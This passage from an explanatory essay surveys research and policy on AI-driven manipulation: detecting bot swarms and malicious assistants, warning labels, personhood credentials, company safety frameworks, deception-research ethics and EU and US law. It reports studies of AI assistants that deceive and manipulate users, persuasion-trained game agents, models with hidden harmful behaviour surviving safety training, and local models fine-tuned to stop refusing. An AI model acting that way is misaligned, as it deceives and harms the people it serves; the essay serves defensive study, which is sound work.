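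Investigators can reduce false accusations by requiring several kinds of evidence, such as shared timing and wording as well as shared discussions. Operators can respond by keeping their accounts in separate discussions. The 33 Zurich accounts almost never appeared in the same discussion, so this test would have missed them. However, accounts that never appear together cannot create the false consensus that makes swarms dangerous.

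### Finding manipulation inside a conversation

*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tests whether a language model can recognise manipulation from the text of a conversation. The researchers had honest and malicious AI assistants advise simulated users on eight kinds of decision, such as how to invest or whether to report wrongdoing at work. They then asked a language model to consider the assistant's intentions and say whether the assistant was manipulative.

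The model almost never accused an honest assistant, but it missed 73% of the malicious ones. When the researchers asked it for a score from 0 to 10 instead and flagged everything above a low threshold, it missed only 20%. They chose the threshold that had worked best in the same experiment, so this method would probably do somewhat worse on new conversations.

The malicious assistants were harder to detect when they planned their approach first. They opened by agreeing with the user and then stressed the risks of the user's plan, so their messages received lower manipulation scores. Detection worked best on financial decisions, perhaps because false claims and pressure to act are easier to recognise there. That is encouraging for detecting fraud, but the users in these conversations were programs, and the detector was not tested against anyone who had practised evading it.

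On a large forum, even a low false alarm rate matters. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are manipulative. The table uses the two miss rates from the experiment, but the false alarm rates are invented.

| Detector | Manipulative conversations found | Honest ones accused | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 73%, no false alarms | 270 | 0 | 100% |
| Misses 73%, 0.5% false alarms | 270 | 495 | 35% |
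| Misses 20%, 5% false alarms | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |

A clean test result is weak evidence here, as it is for the procedure for naming pseudonymous accounts. If a detector flags none of 200 honest conversations, its real false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A forum that banned everyone such a detector flagged could easily ban more honest members than manipulators. It would be safer to use the detector's results to decide which conversations a moderator should read.

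### Warnings and practice

People can also learn to recognise manipulation before they meet it. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. It shows people a weakened example of a trick and explains how the trick works. Most of the research is on misleading news and social media posts, which are easier to test than private conversations.

In a 2022 experiment on YouTube, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed people short videos about manipulation techniques such as emotional language and false dilemmas. Within a day, viewers were about 5 percentage points better than a control group at recognising the technique. The gain is small, but videos are cheap to show to millions of people. Maertens and colleagues studied a game in which players produce fake news. Its effect lasted at least three months when researchers kept testing the players, but largely faded within two months when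 they did not, so people probably need regular practice.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier studies of such games in 2023 and found that players had mainly become more likely to call any headline false. They were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. In a private conversation, someone with this general suspicion might ignore a real warning from their bank as well as a fake one.

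Specific warnings might avoid some of this problem. Wang and colleagues' participants knew the study was about privacy but were only slightly better than chance at spotting which traits a text revealed. Telling people to be careful about what they post is therefore unlikely to achieve much. Staab and colleagues' method explains each guess, so it could show someone the exact phrase that gives away their home town before they post it.

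### An assistant that reads incoming messages

A personal assistant could do the same for incoming messages, checking each conversation for signs of manipulation and warning the user privately. Alon and colleagues propose a similar program that compares what a language model writes with what one would expect in that context.

False alarms from an assistant do less damage than false alarms on a forum. Suppose someone has 200 conversations with strangers in a year, two of them manipulative, and the assistant misses 20% of the manipulative ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The user would get about ten false warnings and one or two real ones that year. That is tolerable if a warning only prompts the user to ring the bank on its published number, though some users would start to ignore the warnings. A manipulator with access to the same assistant could also rewrite a message until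 it raised no warning.

The most serious objection is that a protective assistant may need an intimate model of its user. To recognise that a message about floods is aimed at Ruth's guilt, it has to know that she feels guilty. It would then hold the same information that a manipulator wants. A thief could steal that information, or the company that made the assistant could use it to sell her things.

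One option is to keep the file on the user's own device. GRASP shows that a fairly small model can run there and recognise what a text reveals, though each full round of checking and rewriting takes about 14 seconds. Local storage prevents the company from reading the file only if the software actually keeps it on the device, and it does not protect the file if the device is stolen or hacked. GRASP also had to learn to infer private traits to hide them. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh accept that someone could misuse it for profiling, but note that publicly available models are already better at that.

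A better reply is that many warnings do not require a model of the user. The aleph-IPOMDP works from expectations about the other party. An assistant can likewise flag any request to move savings to a "safe account", because real banks do not ask customers to do this. Such warnings cover a good deal of fraud, where the financial harm is clearest. They would not catch a truthful message that a campaigner had timed to exploit Ruth's guilt, so she would have to decide whether protection against that is worth giving a program so much information about herself.

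## Disclosure, company safeguards, research norms and law

A personal assistant that flags manipulation protects only the people who use it. Governments, platforms and AI companies can also act against whoever runs the persuasive software, by requiring them to disclose it, closing their accounts or fining them. The most popular rule is that a chatbot must identify itself as AI. In experiments, such labels barely reduce how persuasive a chatbot's arguments are. Telling people the chatbot's purpose has worked better, but only honest operators will disclose it.

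### What a label changes

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of disclosure on 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

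| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label told people little, since at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. It would tell them more on a forum, where a bot can pass as a neighbour. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to that situation in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a policy argument by GPT-4o and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human expert or nobody. When it was attributed to nobody, 39% of readers thought a person had written it. The argument moved support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0). These were factual arguments that the researchers had checked for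 errors. A label might do more to reduce the persuasiveness of a bot that relies on an invented life story.

Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI. But people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

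Showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect, even though everyone already knew that a campaign was behind it. People who saw the instructions argued back more and thought worse of the campaign. The experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure mattered, and disclosure may become less effective as people get used to such notices. Disclosure also creates an incentive to lie, because a health department that discloses its purpose loses half its influence while a fraudster who lies loses none.

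More explicit warnings do not always help. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong" made people trust it slightly less, but left them about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. The results rule out a benefit as large, in standard deviations, as that from disclosing the campaign chatbot's instructions. People may find it harder to discount praise than an argument for a policy, or the warning may have been too general.

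Three studies by Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit of matching political advertisements to readers' personalities. That benefit was already small. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates it at about 2,500 extra people persuaded per 100,000, based on ratings of how persuasive the advertisements seemed.

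A label can still be useful if it leaves persuasion unchanged. If Ruth, the resident in the flood barrier example, knows that she is talking to a bot, she may accept its argument but decide not to tell it about her mother, or she may prefer to talk to a neighbour. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not measure how many people would leave the conversation, because they required at least two exchanges. A labelling rule also lets a regulator act against an unlabelled bot without proving that it changed anyone's mind.

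A bot can still be useful when people know it is AI. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested ArgumentBot in ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare. The bot compared each discussion with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts and, at three set times, raised one that nobody had mentioned. In the second of their two experiments, which had 2,611 participants, groups with a bot openly labelled "AI Moderator" came up with an average of 16.6 distinct arguments, against 15.4 in groups without a bot. Groups with the same bot but no AI label averaged 17.4, though the difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions could easily be due to chance. When the bot was labelled "AI Participant" instead, it had no clear effect. People also felt that discussions with either AI-labelled bot represented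 different views less well.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Labels depend on the operator's honesty. A forum could instead ask every account to prove that it belongs to a person. In one design, known as a personhood credential, a trusted issuer checks each person once and gives them a single digital credential. The person's phone can prove to a forum that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone also produces a code that stays the same on that forum but differs on every other site, so the forum can reject a second account from the same person but cannot link the first to their accounts elsewhere.

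Under such a rule, the Zurich researchers would have needed 33 cooperative people to run their 33 Reddit accounts. Those people could still have pasted in AI-written text, because a credential shows who holds an account, not who writes the messages. People might also rent out their credentials. At a hypothetical $20 a month each, a thousand personas would cost $20,000 a month, which would deter a petty fraudster but not a state. A state that issues credentials could also issue them to fake citizens.

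How much anonymity people lose depends on the credential's design and its issuer. Even if forums never learn anyone's name, the issuer may know who enrolled, and a dissident has to trust that nobody has secretly made the credentials traceable. Some people have no identity documents, and alternatives such as iris scans also create sensitive records. Credentials do not hide what people write, so Lermen and colleagues' method of linking accounts by their content would still work.

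After the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would use outside services to check that users were human without learning their names. Checking only accounts that behave suspiciously would spare most users the check, but it would miss bots that don't arouse suspicion.

### What AI companies do

An AI company can intervene before a message reaches a forum. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) defines these operations as attempts to manipulate opinion or politics without revealing the identity or intentions of the people behind them. Because this definition relies on concealment, the company can close an account without first deciding whether a particular argument was manipulative. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI closed the accounts linked to the Russian and Iranian fronts described earlier.

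People whose accounts are closed can move to another service. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic was linked to an actor whose earlier operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Sharing information made it possible to find this link, which also shows that OpenAI's ban had not ended the actor's activity.

Training a model to refuse works best on blatant requests, but opponent modelling is easy to split into innocent-looking tasks, such as summarising someone's posts, listing their worries and drafting a friendly reply. A charity answering a letter might ask for all three. Refusing them would frustrate many honest users, so it makes more sense to look for patterns across an account's requests. But the company then has to analyse its users' conversations, which intrudes on their privacy.

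The leading companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. They have treated manipulation differently:

- **OpenAI** included persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework in 2023 but removed it in April 2025. It said it would deal with the risk through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and through investigations of misuse.
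- **Google DeepMind** added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold concerns models that someone could use to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale.
- **Anthropic** had no threshold for persuasion in its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025, having earlier said that the ability was too poorly understood for a commitment. Its separate usage policy bans influence operations.

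The companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter. A framework designed for catastrophic risks would probably not apply to a bot that deceives a few hundred pensioners, so the omission matters less than it may seem. Usage rules and monitoring are better suited to such cases.

These safeguards do not cover models that people run on their own computers. The company that made such a model cannot withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests. But someone who uses it to manipulate people still needs a forum or messaging service to reach them, and may need a bank to take their money, so one of these organisations may be the last able to stop the manipulation.

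### Ethics statements in research papers

Researchers who build persuasive agents usually admit that others could misuse them, but their ethics statements promise few specific safeguards. The statement for ToMAP, the persuader that tracked its target's objections, is one of the more detailed. It says people should know when an AI is persuading them and be able to opt out, and it discourages experiments that hide the AI's identity. It also promises a controlled release and guidelines against malicious use, though guidelines will not stop someone who intends to ignore them.

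The developers of another program, which rewords a player's remarks in Werewolf to draw a desired response from the next speaker, call for strict safeguards but do not specify any. They had reason to be specific, because 16 human volunteers cast fewer votes, which are a sign of suspicion in Werewolf, against the strongest version of the program than against any of its rivals.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models to infer other players' hidden roles and influence their votes. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. They argue that designers who reward agents for influence should ask whether the agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves a good collective goal. They also suggest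 limiting these rewards with requirements such as truthfulness and consent.

The training used for Werewolf rewarded understanding and influencing other players but did not test whether the goal was good. This does no harm in Werewolf, where the aim is to win a game. A company that copied the method but rewarded sales instead of votes would have a program that reads customers well and pushes them towards whatever the company sells.

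### Risk levels for deception research

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose Deception Research Levels, which are more demanding than a closing statement and resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. A project gets a score from 1 to 4 on each of five questions: how many ethical principles misuse would violate, how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people it would affect and how vulnerable they are. The highest score sets the level. The researchers' intentions do not count, because other people can use a published method for any purpose.

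| Level | Kind of research | Main safeguards added | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief deception, or deception that works only inside a game | Ethics approval, documentation | Aitchison and colleagues' game with soldiers |
| 2 | Longer deception in a bounded setting, with recoverable harm | Access controls, fewer technical details in publications | Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy |
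| 3 | Methods that transfer directly to other settings, or could do lasting harm | Detection and countermeasures developed alongside, outside review | Models with hidden harmful behaviour that survives safety training |
| 4 | Methods that evade detection, or irreversible harm | Notice to a regulator, security audits, restricted publication | A program that disguises which company benefits from changes to real US bills |

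The level 3 requirement to develop a defence with each new attack is the most valuable part, because it would make the people who best understand a deceptive method work on detecting it.

The scoring leaves a lot of room for judgement, as Starace and colleagues' project shows. Their program profiles players in a text adventure and gives them advice that sounds helpful but serves a goal the players do not have. It identified the players' motivations with 98–100% accuracy but their beliefs with only 49%. About 96% of its deception used misdirection, mostly through true statements, which fact-checking would miss. Starace and colleagues rate the project at level 2 because the program is closely tied to its game and the players were language models. But they also write that the method "transfers directly to any persuasion context", which sounds like their description of level 3.

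A larger gap is that the levels apply only if a system leads someone to accept something false. They don't cover a program that picks the true argument most likely to persuade Ruth, and they might not cover *ToMAP* unless the claims it argued for were false. The scheme is also voluntary, and its inventors have done all the scoring so far.

### Favouring cooperation, and deciding what to publish

Another approach is to choose research topics that help honest people more than manipulators. Like Critch and Krueger, Ward (2025) regards modelling other minds as dual-use. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, he recommends faster progress on skills that reliably benefit society. His examples, taken from earlier work on cooperative AI, include trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what someone has observed.

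Some skills are easier than others to develop without also helping manipulators. Better prediction of what people will misunderstand helps both teachers and cheats, whereas a reliable way to check claims helps honest sellers and hurts dishonest ones. ArgumentBot is another good candidate for development because it looks for what a discussion lacks, and so needs no model of any participant's weaknesses.

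Researchers still have to decide whether to publish work that is useful for both manipulation and defence. Starace and colleagues argue that deceptive abilities appear in capable models without anyone asking for them, so avoiding the subject only leaves researchers less prepared. Publication also lets others find mistakes, such as the calculation error behind the claim that a profile had significantly improved GPT-4's persuasion. A well-funded intelligence service can probably reproduce most of this work even if it is not published.

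The case for withholding material is stronger when the likely misusers are less skilled. A fraud gang that could never design a training method may be able to run a finished program. So it seems sensible to publish results, general methods and defences, and to hold back models trained to persuade, collections of personal profiles and prompts tuned to exploit particular groups. A paper can report that tailoring raised clicks on phishing emails without releasing the software that wrote them. Outside researchers would still need some way to check the results, such as supervised access to the withheld material.

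### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To establish a breach, a regulator has to show that several conditions are all met. The table applies these conditions to two bots. The first poses as a local resident, infers from Ruth's posts that she worries about her mother, and truthfully tells her that the barrier would protect her mother's flat. Ruth then signs the petition. The second poses as her bank and frightens her into transferring her savings. The verdicts in the table are interpretations of the Act, not court rulings.

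| What the regulator must show | Forum bot | Fake bank |
|---|---|---|
| Someone marketed, put into service or used an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| It used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, because of the false identity | Yes |
| The aim or effect was to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, since Ruth can check the argument | Yes |
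| This caused a decision that the person would not otherwise have made | Hard to prove | Yes |
| The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to | No | Yes |

The ban therefore probably does not cover the forum bot. Even if the petition did serious harm, causation would be hard to prove. Suppose 30% of residents would have signed anyway and the bot raises the share to 33%. Only one signature in eleven is due to the bot, and nobody can tell which ones. The Act also covers effects on groups, so the operator's records of which messages worked could be the best evidence.

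A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Ruth's guilt about her mother is not one of these vulnerabilities. The main ban does cover fraud, but fraud was already a crime.

The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. It also exempts most testing before a product goes on sale, but not trials in real-world conditions, so a company could not rely on this exemption to try out a manipulative product on forum users without their knowledge.

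### Transparency, profiling and bot laws

The Act's transparency duties are a better fit for the forum bot. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that talk directly to people have had to make sure those people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Someone who builds a bot and runs it under a false human name would probably count as its provider and break this rule, even if nobody was harmed. Providers do not have to disclose what the bot is for, although disclosing this halved persuasion in an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they target people using personal data, to explain how.

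The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers profiling, which means using software to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their interests, health or behaviour. An organisation that compiles a profile needs a legal basis and must normally tell the person about it. The rules are stricter for data about political opinions, health and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that these stricter rules also apply to information that reveals such things indirectly. The ruling matters for attribute inference, which relies on indirect clues. People can object to profiling, and can stop it if its purpose is direct marketing.

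The GDPR gives Ruth strong rights against whoever profiled her, but she can use them only if she learns that the profile exists, and a covert operator will not tell her. The law therefore restrains a supermarket or a chatbot company, which has an address and a reputation to protect, far better than a fraudster abroad.

American states have concentrated on disclosure, and their laws differ in what they cover:

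- California's law of 2019 bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. A clear disclosure avoids liability.
- Utah requires businesses to admit that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks.
- Maine bans businesses from using chatbots that could make a reasonable consumer think they are human, unless they disclose the truth.
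- California's newer law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

A bot collecting signatures for a petition could fall outside all four, since it sells nothing, offers no companionship and is not meant to influence an election.

### Why intelligence services mostly escape

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR does not apply to national security. EU governments insisted on keeping responsibility for national security. The AI Act's exclusion does not cover ordinary policing, so a police force that used a manipulative chatbot would still be subject to the Act even if it described the work as a security matter. European regulators also have no realistic way to fine a foreign intelligence agency, such as one in Russia.

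The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life even when a government cites national security, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception lacked adequate safeguards. People in Britain can complain about the intelligence agencies to a special tribunal, and a committee of parliamentarians examines the agencies' work. In the United States, the president must approve covert actions and report them to Congress. American law also forbids covert action intended to influence politics, public opinion or the media in the United States, but this does not protect people in other countries, who are the usual targets.

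Complaints are a weak check on covert manipulation, because people who do not know an agency has modelled and misled them have no reason to go to a tribunal. Inspectors with access to an agency's files can look for abuses without waiting for a complaint. When inspectors miss something or stay silent, the public has to rely on leaks such as the JTRIG slides, which appeared years after the unit began operating.
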